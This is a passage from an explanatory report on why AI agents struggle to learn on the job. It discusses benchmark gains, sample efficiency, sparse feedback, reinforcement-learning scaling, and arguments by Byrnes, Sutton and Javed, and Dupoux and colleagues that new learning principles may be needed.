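and it completes $0.75^5 \approx 23.7\%$ of full ladders. Both figures are close to those of Opus 5, and so are most of the figures for individual levels:

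| Ladders cleared up to level (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 with feedback and revision | 85.8 | 56.7 | 39.2 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| Imaginary agent with no memory | 75.0 | 56.3 | 42.2 | 31.6 | 23.7 |

Opus 5 may still have learned something, because the levels become more demanding. The average checklist grows from 19 items on the first level to 37 on the fifth. If an agent never learned and got each item right 99% of the time, its chance of passing the whole checklist would fall from 83% to 69%. An agent whose pass rate stayed steady might therefore have been learning just enough to offset the longer checklists.

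In the run with feedback, agents also had higher pass rates at later levels, but this may not reflect learning. They typically passed 55% of the second levels they reached and 80% of the fifth. But agents reach the fifth level on few ladders, and those tend to be the ones that suit them. Suppose an agent with no memory has a 90% chance of passing each level on half the ladders and a 30% chance on the other half. It will pass 60% of first levels, 75% of the second levels it reaches and 84% of the third, because easy ladders make up a growing share of those that remain.

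To separate learning from the effects of selection and difficulty, researchers would need a run with the agents' experience erased. Zhao and colleagues say that resetting the harness before each ladder, and changing nothing else, would measure the value of what agents carry over between ladders. They do not report such a run, so the gain from experience on this exam has not yet been measured.

Resetting agents only between ladders would still not measure what they learn within one. But the exam can also start an agent at a later level and supply the files it needs from earlier levels. Researchers could therefore give the fourth level to both a new agent and one that had worked through the first three. If both had the same files, any difference in their results would come from experience.

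### Short sequences and frozen weights

The longest job in *Continual Learning Bench* consists of 120 poker hands and the shortest of 12 forecasts, whereas a busy agent might complete thousands of tasks in a year. Gains over such short sequences are a poor guide to gains over a year. They could understate the longer-term gains, because some useful patterns only become visible after hundreds of cases, or overstate them, because memory can deteriorate with use. When GPT-5.4 kept rewriting its lessons, for example, it did worse after 400 puzzles than after 100.

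Neither *Continual Learning Bench* nor the *Continual Learning Exam* has tested agents that change their weights. Their results therefore show what frozen models can do with context, notes and stored skills, but not whether training on the same experience would have worked better. The same measure of gain would also work for agents that change their weights, provided the scaffold reset the weights and any notes to their original state before each task in the wiped run.

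A gain also doesn't show why an agent improved. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends tracking which memories survive and whether the agent retrieves and uses them, and comparing the results with those of an agent with frozen memory. This would help distinguish an agent that never recorded a lesson from one that recorded it and then ignored it, as happened in the disease job.

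Even a large gain may reflect only knowledge of one environment. An agent that remembers that a particular database stores prices in cents can score as well on that database as an agent that has learned to check the units in any unfamiliar database. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing them on a database neither has seen, alongside an agent with no prior experience. The agent that knows only about the cents would have no advantage over the inexperienced one.

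## Sample efficiency and feedback as competing bottlenecks

An agent that remembered everything could still learn slowly. In *Continual Learning Bench*, for example, one agent ignored relevant patient data already in its notes, so better storage would not have helped it. Some researchers think the main problem is that models learn too little from each experience. Others think most experience includes no feedback on whether the model did well, so even an excellent learner could learn little from it.

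### How much models learn from each example

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, told Patel in a November 2025 podcast interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means applying what one has learned from some cases to new ones.

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model that excels at hard tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

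Patel estimates the difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has been given 100,000 times as much language as that person.

His comparison with robots doesn't involve language. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their models still can't use robots for complex, open-ended tasks. The robots themselves aren't the obstacle. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of the robotics company Physical Intelligence says that robots could already clean an entire house more than a decade ago when a person controlled them.

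These comparisons concern training, which is slow. A trained model can sometimes learn quickly from its context, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Sutskever's claim is therefore too broad if it covers every kind of learning, but it remains plausible for learning through training and for work that differs a lot from a model's training data.

### Do evolution and childhood explain the difference?

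A person learning to operate a robot already has relevant abilities, and Sutskever accepts that evolution probably gave people a great deal of help with vision, hearing and movement. But he doubts that evolution can explain how people learn mathematics and programming, because both are too recent to have shaped it. Models now outperform the average person at both, yet he thinks people are still better at learning them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, though he adds that human neurons may also do more computation than researchers assume.

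The size of the genome also limits what evolution can have supplied. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the entire body. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a polemical essay against AI hype, points out that even a small language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 12 gigabytes. So evolution can't have given people anything like a pretrained model's weights. It could have given them good learning rules, which take up much less space, and Patel thinks it did. If so, Sutskever is right that people have a better learning method, and evolution explains where they got it.

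Childhood experience is harder to dismiss as a reason people learn new skills with little practice. A sixteen-year-old who starts driving lessons has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours and knows a lot about how objects move and what other people are likely to do. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues showed how much such knowledge matters by changing a simple video game so that ladders and other objects no longer looked familiar. People needed less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the altered version.

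Patel replies that self-driving companies have needed at least 1,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's whole life. He doesn't show the calculation, and the companies also want their cars to be much safer than a teenage driver. He estimates that counting everything a child sees and hears raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are born blind or deaf receive much less of this data and are just as intelligent, so he doubts that the extra data explains much.

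A fairer comparison is between an educated adult and a pretrained model, each learning a new skill. The adult might try a textbook problem once or twice. According to Patel, a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, and developers pay hundreds of experts to prepare material for a single skill. Patel is describing industry practice, not a controlled experiment. Still, the head start humans get from evolution and childhood can't easily explain the difference, because pretraining has already given the model a broad education.

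Larger models need less data, so scale might seem to be the answer. A well-known formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study predicts a model's error as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. The study estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If a developer has divided its computing budget optimally between size and data, the term for size is then about 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. It would need $1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$ times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny compared with a gap of 100,000.

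Bigger versions of the same models therefore won't learn language from as little text as a child does. But the formula describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, so we can infer little from it about how fast a trained model can learn a new job. A better training method could also change the formula's constants.

### Learning that speeds up later learning

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that language models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which tasks build on one another. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts will learn the next one faster, which is called positive forward transfer. If the new concept also improves her understanding of earlier ones, that is called positive backward transfer.

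Suppose two agents learn the bookkeeping systems of one company after another without forgetting anything. One agent needs 100 worked examples for every system, so ten systems require 1,000. The other notices what the systems have in common and needs half as many examples for each new one: 100, then 50, then 25. It needs no more than about 200 in total, however many systems it learns. While learning the fifth system, it might also realize why the first records refunds so strangely, and make fewer mistakes there without more practice. The agents differ only in what they learn from each example.

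As evidence, Lampinen notes that models have trained on enormous numbers of tasks and still can't learn an entirely new domain as efficiently and reliably as one might hope. In the simulated bank, lessons from earlier tasks didn't help with new ones, which fits this description, though those tasks may have had little in common. In the frozen lake, where the tasks did have something in common, training improved forward transfer within one kind of environment. Nobody has shown that the improvement extends to learning in general.

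Lampinen doesn't think every goal requires human-level sample efficiency. A model might still discover something new in a field of mathematics even if a mathematician might learn that field more efficiently.

### One verdict for hundreds of decisions

A model that learns from few examples still needs feedback that shows it what to learn. In the standard form of reinforcement learning that Sutskever describes to Patel, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, which researchers call a sparse reward. Training then applies that grade to every step, so it encourages the bad steps in a successful run and discourages the good steps in a failed one. Working out which steps mattered, known as credit assignment, gets harder as runs get longer.

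Suppose an agent makes 300 decisions during a job, each either right or wrong. A complete list of which ones were right would contain 300 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A verdict of pass or fail contains at most one. It contains less if the agent could have guessed the result. If the agent passes with probability *p*, the verdict is worth on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

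bits. This is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 90% and only 0.08 at 99% or 1%. Verdicts therefore teach an agent very little about work that it nearly always fails, or about how to turn good work into extremely reliable work.

The agent can learn more by comparing many runs. Suppose it checks the logs first on half its jobs, and this raises its success rate on those jobs from 50% to 60%. It needs about 400 jobs before the difference is twice the statistical uncertainty, which takes 20 working days at 20 jobs a day. If checking the logs first raises success by only one percentage point, the agent needs about 40,000 jobs, or eight years. An agent in one office can't shorten this by running 40,000 practice attempts in parallel, as a developer can.

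The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) applies similar reasoning to training efficiency. Late in pretraining, each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information. A reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens and ends in one verdict gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's task of a million tokens gives at most 0.000001. The essay acknowledges that some bits are more useful than others, because knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is nearly useless.

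*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives this difference much more weight. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, though each step covers many attempts. Training a model to imitate its own successful runs supplies information about every token but works less well. The essay speculates that this is because most of those tokens have little to do with success, while the few bits in the verdicts on each attempt are all about the task.

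A few bits of well-targeted feedback can still change a model only a little. According to the same essay, reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already given them most of the ability they need, and the gains are fairly narrow. An agent that learned only from judgments of its work might therefore become more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do, but it would struggle to learn an unfamiliar trade.

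### What more reinforcement learning costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much computing power reinforcement learning needs. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published of its reasoning model o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation for thinking about each answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, Ord calculated, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 showed a roughly similar trend.

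Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match one of the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each model used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times as much thinking to get the same benefit. Reinforcement learning seemed to need twice as many factors of ten as thinking, so Ord's educated guess was 1,000,000 times as much.

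Such poor returns didn't matter much while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget. If pretraining costs *P* and reinforcement learning costs *R*, using ten times as much of the latter multiplies the total cost by

$$\frac{P + 10R}{P + R}$$

which is only 1.09 when *R* is 1% of *P*, but 5.5 when the two are equal. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. A further millionfold increase for Grok 4 would use five years of the world's electricity production. Ord expected cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning to end after perhaps one more factor of ten.

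Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about Ord's factor of 10,000. The OpenAI charts it is based on have few data points and no numbers on the axis for computing power. With added computation, a newer training method also improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, a widely used one, although researchers tested the newer method at a much smaller scale. If the slope in OpenAI's charts doubled in the same way, the factor would shrink to 100.

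The small amount of information in each run doesn't explain the slope either. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as some other method, its line on a chart like Ord's would shift sideways but stay just as steep. The line would be less steep only if reinforcement learning became less efficient as training went on, for example because runs got longer.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which cost money every time somebody uses the model. But Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year. One OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in April 2025, and another needed about 5 million to match that score in December.

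Models have also improved a great deal since Ord wrote, both in METR's time horizons and on ARC-AGI-3. Scaling clearly still improves models, though his essay might lead one to expect otherwise. However, developers rarely publish how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether he was wrong about its returns or other improvements made up for low returns.

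### Work that nobody grades

Ord's estimate concerns mathematics problems, which a computer can grade. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most work provides no comparable feedback. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a company, but no large collection of complete records of people doing it, like the one GitHub has for programming. Training on the advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed says better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because the data the model would need to learn from doesn't exist.

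An automatic grade can also be misleading. Reed reports that maintainers of the software projects in the SWE-bench benchmark would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept. An agent trained on those grades would improve more at passing the grader than at writing code that people want.

For many jobs, feedback also arrives late. An agent that managed month-long projects would see twelve outcomes a year, each the result of thousands of decisions and a good deal of luck. A project can fail because a supplier went bankrupt, and the agent might then abandon a good plan.

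Reed expects the missing information to come from using models throughout the economy, because customer preferences and market demand become clear only when people react to something. If he is right, learning on the job becomes more important, since models would have to learn many skills through ordinary work. But his claim that the relevant data doesn't exist is too strong for some office work. Editors correct drafts and accountants reject expense claims every day. Companies could record much of this feedback, although they may not want to share it with an AI developer.

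### Comments, corrections and self-assessment

A colleague's comment can carry far more information than a verdict. A colleague who says "You should have checked the logs before you edited the code" identifies one of the agent's 300 decisions, which alone provides about 8 bits ($\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$), and also suggests a better choice. In the simulated bank, Mistral Large did much better with corrections than with verdicts alone, so poor feedback was evidently limiting its performance. But even with corrections it never solved most of the tasks, so feedback wasn't the only limit.

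People also learn without waiting for anyone's comment. Sutskever points out that a teenage driver can tell immediately how well the lesson is going. In reinforcement learning, a value function plays this role by estimating, at each point in a run, how likely the run is to succeed. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows at once that something went wrong. Write $V_t$ for the estimate after step *t*. If the final estimate $V_T$ equals the verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

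$$V_T - V_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1})$$

so the changes in the estimate divide the verdict among the steps. If an agent starts a job with a 70% chance of success and fails, it has lost 0.7 in total. If its estimate fell from 0.7 to 0.2 when it deleted a configuration file, that step accounts for 0.5 of the loss, and the agent can learn from the mistake before the job is over.

This works only if the estimates are good. Patel mentions that DeepSeek-R1's developers found it hard to judge unfinished work, partly because a programmer may follow a wrong idea for a while and then correct it. Sutskever expects value functions to work eventually, but he thinks they would mainly make reinforcement learning faster and wouldn't remove the deeper problem of poor generalisation.

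An agent that estimates how well it did is also likely to miss the problems it missed while doing the work. If it doesn't recognize that a piece of code is insecure, it won't lower its estimate after writing it. Self-assessment is more trustworthy when the agent can check part of the work against something external, such as by running a test or comparing two totals that should match.

### Why fixing one bottleneck isn't enough

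An experience improves an agent's later work only if it provides usable feedback, the agent draws the right lesson, and the agent keeps that lesson and applies it when it matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 40%, 25% and 50%. Then 5% of the agent's experiences would improve its later work (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5). Perfect feedback would raise this to 12.5%, a perfect ability to draw lessons to 20%, and perfect storage and retrieval to 10%. The real chances surely differ between jobs. The main bottleneck might be storage for a programming agent with good tests, and feedback for an agent that negotiates contracts.

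Better storage can do harm if the lessons are bad. Suppose 60% of an agent's lessons are right and save ten minutes per use, while the other 40% are wrong and waste 20 minutes. The agent loses two minutes per use on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2). If it forgot everything overnight, the losses would end with the day, but with perfect storage they continue until somebody finds the bad lessons. But an agent that draws excellent lessons and keeps none of them will diagnose the same missing database every morning.

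Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another. An agent that understands why checking the logs helps doesn't need 400 jobs to learn that it helps. An agent that doesn't understand why can still discover the pattern, but only if it has kept records of those jobs. When a customer complains in March about a decision the agent made in January, the complaint is useful feedback only if the agent can find out what it did and why.

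## The case that the obstacle is fundamental

Better storage, clearer feedback and higher sample efficiency would each help a model learn from experience, but some researchers doubt that all three together would be enough. They think the obstacle is fundamental, meaning that no refinement of current pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolds would remove it, and that a new learning principle is needed. The obstacle would instead be an engineering problem if developers could overcome it by combining known methods better.

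Suppose an agent took notes all day and trained its weights on them every night. Developers know how to do both, so if ten years of work made the combination reliable, the obstacle would have been a very hard engineering problem. The obstacle would be fundamental if the agent never gained an idea it didn't already have, however much it trained.

### Byrnes's argument about frozen weights

The most specific argument comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the research institute Astera. It has three premises and a conclusion:

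1. Real continual learning builds new concepts on top of one another over years, without finished examples to copy.
2. A model with frozen weights would have to do this with its activations alone, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads its context.
3. In practice, a trained network cannot use its activations to emulate millions of steps of another learning algorithm.
4. Longer contexts and better notes will therefore not give a frozen model real continual learning.

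Byrnes's standard example of real learning is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that plays board games. It starts with random weights and improves by playing against itself and adjusting its weights after each batch of games, without being shown how an expert plays. Byrnes puts the human brain in the same class because people invented mathematics and science without an outside teacher. He also distinguishes knowledge from information. A notebook can hold information, but no set of notebooks would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert she might become by 35.

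Byrnes imagines a data centre full of artificial geniuses, sealed off from the world with a simulated environment to live in for the equivalent of 100 years. If they learned as people do, they would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. If they were instead copies of a language model whose weights never change, they could talk and write for a century, but everything they discovered in year 60 would have to reach the copies working in year 61 as text.

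Byrnes considers whether a model could learn a new science from text alone. He imagines putting a long textbook in the context window, about a science wildly different from anything in the model's training data. He is sure that the model could not criticise the science or add to it. If he is right, a century of the models' own writing would not help them either, because it would only amount to a longer textbook.

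Byrnes also describes a version of the experiment that somebody could run. A developer would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and then give it linear algebra textbooks to read. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on hard questions whose answers are not in the books. The subject's concepts depend on one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means little to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. Weeks of study change a student's brain, whereas the model's weights stay the same as it reads.

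Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and it would be expensive because it requires pretraining a capable model from scratch. He relies instead on indirect evidence. For example, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and models tend to do worse in unusual private codebases than on familiar tasks. Both observations fit his view, but they would also fit a model that learns new concepts from context slowly or unreliably.

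### Why copying a learner is hard

The third premise involves two learning algorithms, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a transformer is trained, as in algorithm distillation, to imitate another program as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million steps, and the transformer's weights are then fixed. The transformer may well play as skilfully as the program did at any stage it observed. But if the original program kept training, it would keep improving, perhaps by finding strategies it had never tried. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not, because with fixed weights it would have to reproduce what happens when another network changes its weights millions of times.

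He accepts that an ideal imitator could do it. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program, would eventually identify the program behind the moves, including its rule for learning, and could then run that program. But no real computer can carry it out, and training a transformer finds only the closest match among the functions a transformer can compute.

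Depth is one limit on what a large language model can compute. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and the last layer's results can reach the first layer again only after the model has written a token. A model with 100 layers can therefore take about 100 sequential steps per token. Learning needs many more, because each change to the weights depends on the changes before it.

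Writing tokens gives the model more steps. Over 10,000 tokens, the same model could take a million steps in sequence. But each token carries little information back to the first layer, at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits if the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens. A small learner with a million weights of 16 bits each has a state of 16 million bits, so writing it down once would take almost a million tokens.

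Exact emulation is therefore hopeless in practice, though Byrnes grants that it is possible in principle. But a mathematician writes down a definition and a few examples, not the state of her brain, and these are enough for her because she already understands them. The disagreement is over whether a frozen model can write equally short notes that let it use a new concept the next time it reads them.

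### Objections to each premise

The first premise sets a very high standard, since neither accountants nor most researchers have to invent a field as deep as linear algebra. Some of Byrnes's critics argue that even AI research could be automated without this kind of learning, because statistics and computer science already supply most of the concepts it needs. If they are right, the premise could be true of a century in a sealed data centre but have little relevance to most jobs.

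A related objection is that ten years ago, somebody could have used the same reasoning to argue that no transformer would ever complete an eight-hour programming task, since people learn a lot about the code while doing one. Byrnes replies that anyone who knows enough can do such a task without real learning. A person who had read code day and night for a century could do it by recombining what she already knew. This is a fair description of how a model might succeed, but it makes his claim harder to test, because he can describe almost any success as recombination. The linear algebra experiment would avoid this problem.

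Critics of the second premise say activations can do more than it implies. A model stores the numbers computed for each earlier token and uses them when it processes later ones, so a good explanation in the context can work somewhat like a change to the weights. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations it can easily use, and for trying a different one when the first doesn't help. LaMer's agents learned to write better diagnoses of their failures in much this way, although their puzzles required no new concepts.

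Byrnes answers that such an explanation is only another page of the textbook. He thinks no written explanation could teach eigenvectors to a model that had never been trained on matrices, because understanding them takes more sequential steps than a single pass through the model's layers allows. His critics reply that he hasn't ruled out that one could work for a larger model, or for a model trained for a long time to write such explanations. Neither side has an experiment that settles this.

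The evidence against the third premise comes mostly from small networks, including those trained by algorithm distillation, and Byrnes distrusts it. He compares the trained network to someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a video game opponent's weak point, then beats the same opponent in five minutes. The second player has learned how to win that fight but hasn't learned how to learn. Byrnes suggests a better test, in which researchers stop recording the original learner well before it has mastered the task, train a network to imitate those records, and check whether the network goes on to play better than anything in them.

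Byrnes extends the premise to meta-reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for learning well without requiring it to imitate anyone. He allows that in-context learning might match what people can learn in about a minute. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the rules of unfamiliar games that take people up to about 20 minutes, so the limit is probably higher. Byrnes could reply that the games recombine familiar ideas. Much useful learning takes longer than a few minutes of play but less than 20 years of study, and he doesn't show where in that range a frozen model has to stop.

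The transformer's depth limit also does not apply to every possible language model. A recurrent network carries numbers forward from each step to the next, and if it carried enough of them, it could in principle revise them much as training revises weights. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle, but he expects that no practical training run would find such a learning rule, and that the rule would run far too slowly if one did.

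Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to models whose weights stay fixed. Byrnes says that a language model that regularly trained on its own output would count as a continual learner in his sense. He doubts that models could get new concepts into their weights this way, but his argument doesn't establish that. He also warns against concluding that language models are unintelligent or can't scale to superintelligence. A system might become superhuman in many fields using concepts that people have already developed, and it might help researchers invent a better learning algorithm.

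### A world too large for any fixed model

Richard Sutton, a co-author of the research on loss of plasticity, and his former student Khurram Javed have a different reason for thinking that an agent must never stop learning. *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), from the Alberta AI institute Amii, presents it as the "big world hypothesis". For many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best action in every situation, or even how good each situation is. Sutton and Javed expect this to remain true as computers grow. One reason to agree is that the world includes other computers, so it becomes more complex as they grow.

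Even a world that never changes can reward constant learning. Suppose an agent has 1,000 clients but room for detailed knowledge of only 100. Jobs arrive in runs of 50 for one client before the next client's begin. An agent that learned 100 clients and then stopped would do 10% of its jobs well. Another agent spends the first five jobs of each run learning about the client, overwriting what it knew about an earlier one, and does the other 45 well, which is 90%. In general, with runs of *L* jobs, *m* jobs needed to relearn a client, and room for *k* clients out of *n*, constant relearning is better when

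$$1 - \frac{m}{L} > \frac{k}{n}$$

The comparison reverses if clients arrive in random order, because the agent would forget each client before that client's next job. The argument therefore depends on the near future resembling the recent past, as it usually does in an office.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) states the goal of such an agent formally. It should minimise its average error over an unlimited future,

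$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \text{capacity} \le C$$

where $\ell_t$ is its error at time *t* and *C* limits how much it can hold. The error splits into two parts that closely resemble forgetting and loss of plasticity. In the example, an agent that meets an old client again makes mistakes because it has forgotten her, but it was right to forget, since it needed the room. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, develop the idea further and likewise conclude that an agent too small to hold the best fixed solution should keep adapting.

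These papers work out what follows if the world is big in this sense, but they don't measure whether it is. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* proposes that researchers design artificial worlds so that extra capacity never brings diminishing returns and the best finite agent never stops learning. Experiments in such a world could compare learning methods, but they couldn't show that an accountant's office has the same properties.

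*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different models converge on the same description of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds might find the rules that generate the real one and then act well without further learning. The two hypotheses may be right about different kinds of knowledge. A large model could learn the laws of physics once, since they fit on a few pages, but nobody can derive from them which database a company's tests require.

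The argument also leaves open where an agent should keep what it learns. An agent with frozen weights and a large disk could store notes on all 1,000 clients and read the right ones before each job, so it would rarely have to relearn a client from scratch. The big world hypothesis implies that some part of the system must keep changing, but the weights have to change only if notes can't hold what the agent needs to know.

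### Sutton's objection to imitation

Sutton goes further than the hypothesis requires. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that he considers reinforcement learning "basic AI" and contrasted its aim of understanding the world with that of language models. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he thinks generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries. This criticism fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits less well when the model has also learned from the results of its actions through reinforcement learning and can run tests using a scaffold, although it still depends on other people's tests and rewards.

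Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. The pair also call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that no simulator can match the world's complexity. Oak Lab's goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. As founders of a lab built around this approach, Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the claim that others are taking the wrong approach.

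On the same podcast, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments with that algorithm mainly showed that it preserves a network's ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting. But if he is right, forgetting is an engineering problem, since the cure is a modest change to ordinary training. The Decoder reports that he still says deep learning needs "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas", so he must think the fundamental problem is something other than forgetting.

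*The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025) outlines a proposed agent that learns a model of its world, plans with it, and keeps updating every component. Each weight has its own step size, which determines how far one error can move it, and the agent tunes the step sizes by checking how well it does on the data that arrives next. A weight that tracks a client's changing prices might then move quickly, while one that encodes basic arithmetic hardly moves. The agent also keeps creating new abstractions from its experience, which would meet Byrnes's demand for new concepts. This is probably the hardest part, and the one for which existing language model training offers the least guidance.

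### Watching, acting and switching between them

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that models don't learn generally from experience because engineers do most of the work of learning for them. Engineers choose the data, decide the order of the training stages and monitor progress. A toddler with a new toy does all this for herself. She may shake it, watch another child use it, listen to an adult's instructions or stop and imagine what it could do, and she decides when to switch from one to another.

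System A, the first of the three parts they propose, learns from observation. For example, six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces, just from what they see around them. Language models learn this way during pretraining. The method works well with huge amounts of data, but the learner can't decide what to look at next and struggles to tell causes from correlations.

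System B learns from action, as reinforcement learning does. Babies learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling until something works, not by copying adults. This kind of learning can discover new solutions, but it usually needs many attempts and a clearly defined reward.

Each system could make up for the other's weaknesses. If System A can predict what an action will do, System B can plan ahead and needs fewer blind attempts. System A's mistakes also show where to explore. Suppose an agent presses a switch that it predicted would do nothing, and a light comes on. The surprise gives it a reason to press the switch again, which provides evidence of cause and effect that watching alone would not.

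System M, for meta-control, would select which kind of learning to use. It would receive a few summary signals, such as uncertainty and prediction error, and open or close the connections between A, B and a memory of past episodes, without handling images or movements itself. During sleep, for example, the brain shuts out most signals from the senses, blocks movement and replays recent experience. A language model's training also uses both kinds of learning, but its developer fixes the order in advance.

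Dupoux and colleagues would keep System M itself fixed during an agent's life, like an instinct. This may seem odd, since people learn at school how to study. They answer that a fixed controller could still direct attention to a teacher's words and pass them on to the systems that learn. To find a good controller, they propose to imitate evolution. An agent's "genes" φ determine System M and the starting state of the other two systems, and an outer process searches for the genes that lead to the best life:

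$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0,B_0,\dots,A_K,B_K), \qquad (A_{i+1},B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{Env})$$

The second expression describes learning during one life, in which A and B change through contact with the environment, Env, under the control of M. The first expression scores the whole life with a measure $\mathcal{L}$ that the researchers design, where lower is better. Each life therefore provides only one data point for the search. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of experiences, for a total of at least 10¹² learning steps.

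The paper reports no experiments. Dupoux and colleagues call System M "a blueprint, a conceptual sketch" and think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away. Their evidence comes from studies of animals and children, and from AI systems that contain separate pieces of the design. MuZero, for example, combines a learned model of a game with planning and plays at a superhuman level, but engineers fixed its training procedure in advance. This evidence does not show that the three systems would work together, or that a simpler design would fail.

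Their claim that deployed models "learn essentially nothing" is also too strong unless learning means changing the weights. They acknowledge that researchers are working on ways for models to adapt while in use, but regard these as minor variations on a rigid system. One test they propose compares how many tries people and machines need to learn a new video game. On a similar measure, GPT-6 Astra with its weights frozen used fewer actions than the median successful person on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore pass this kind of test without the proposed architecture, though passing doesn't make it an autonomous learner.

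It is debatable whether their proposal calls for a new learning principle. Learning by prediction, learning by reward and the replay of old experience all exist already, and Dupoux and colleagues mainly want to join them and automate the decisions that engineers now make. A scaffold that started a training run when notes stopped helping could even serve as a crude System M. By the definition above, the obstacle would then be an engineering one, though on a scale that nobody has attempted. It would be fundamental only if the search for a good controller failed for reasons that more computing power couldn't overcome.

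### Frozen weights or language models as such

These researchers all criticize language models, but their arguments differ, and some would no longer be convincing if a language model could keep learning after its release.

| Argument | Would regular weight updates answer it? | Could a language model still be the core of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: activations can't replace years of learning | Yes, if the updates produce new concepts | Yes, as far as the argument goes |
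| Sutton and Javed: the world is too large for a fixed model | Yes, and good notes might too | Yes |
| Sutton: imitating people is the wrong foundation | No | No |
| Dupoux and colleagues: engineers do the learning for the model | Only if the agent also decides what and how to learn | Perhaps as part of System A |

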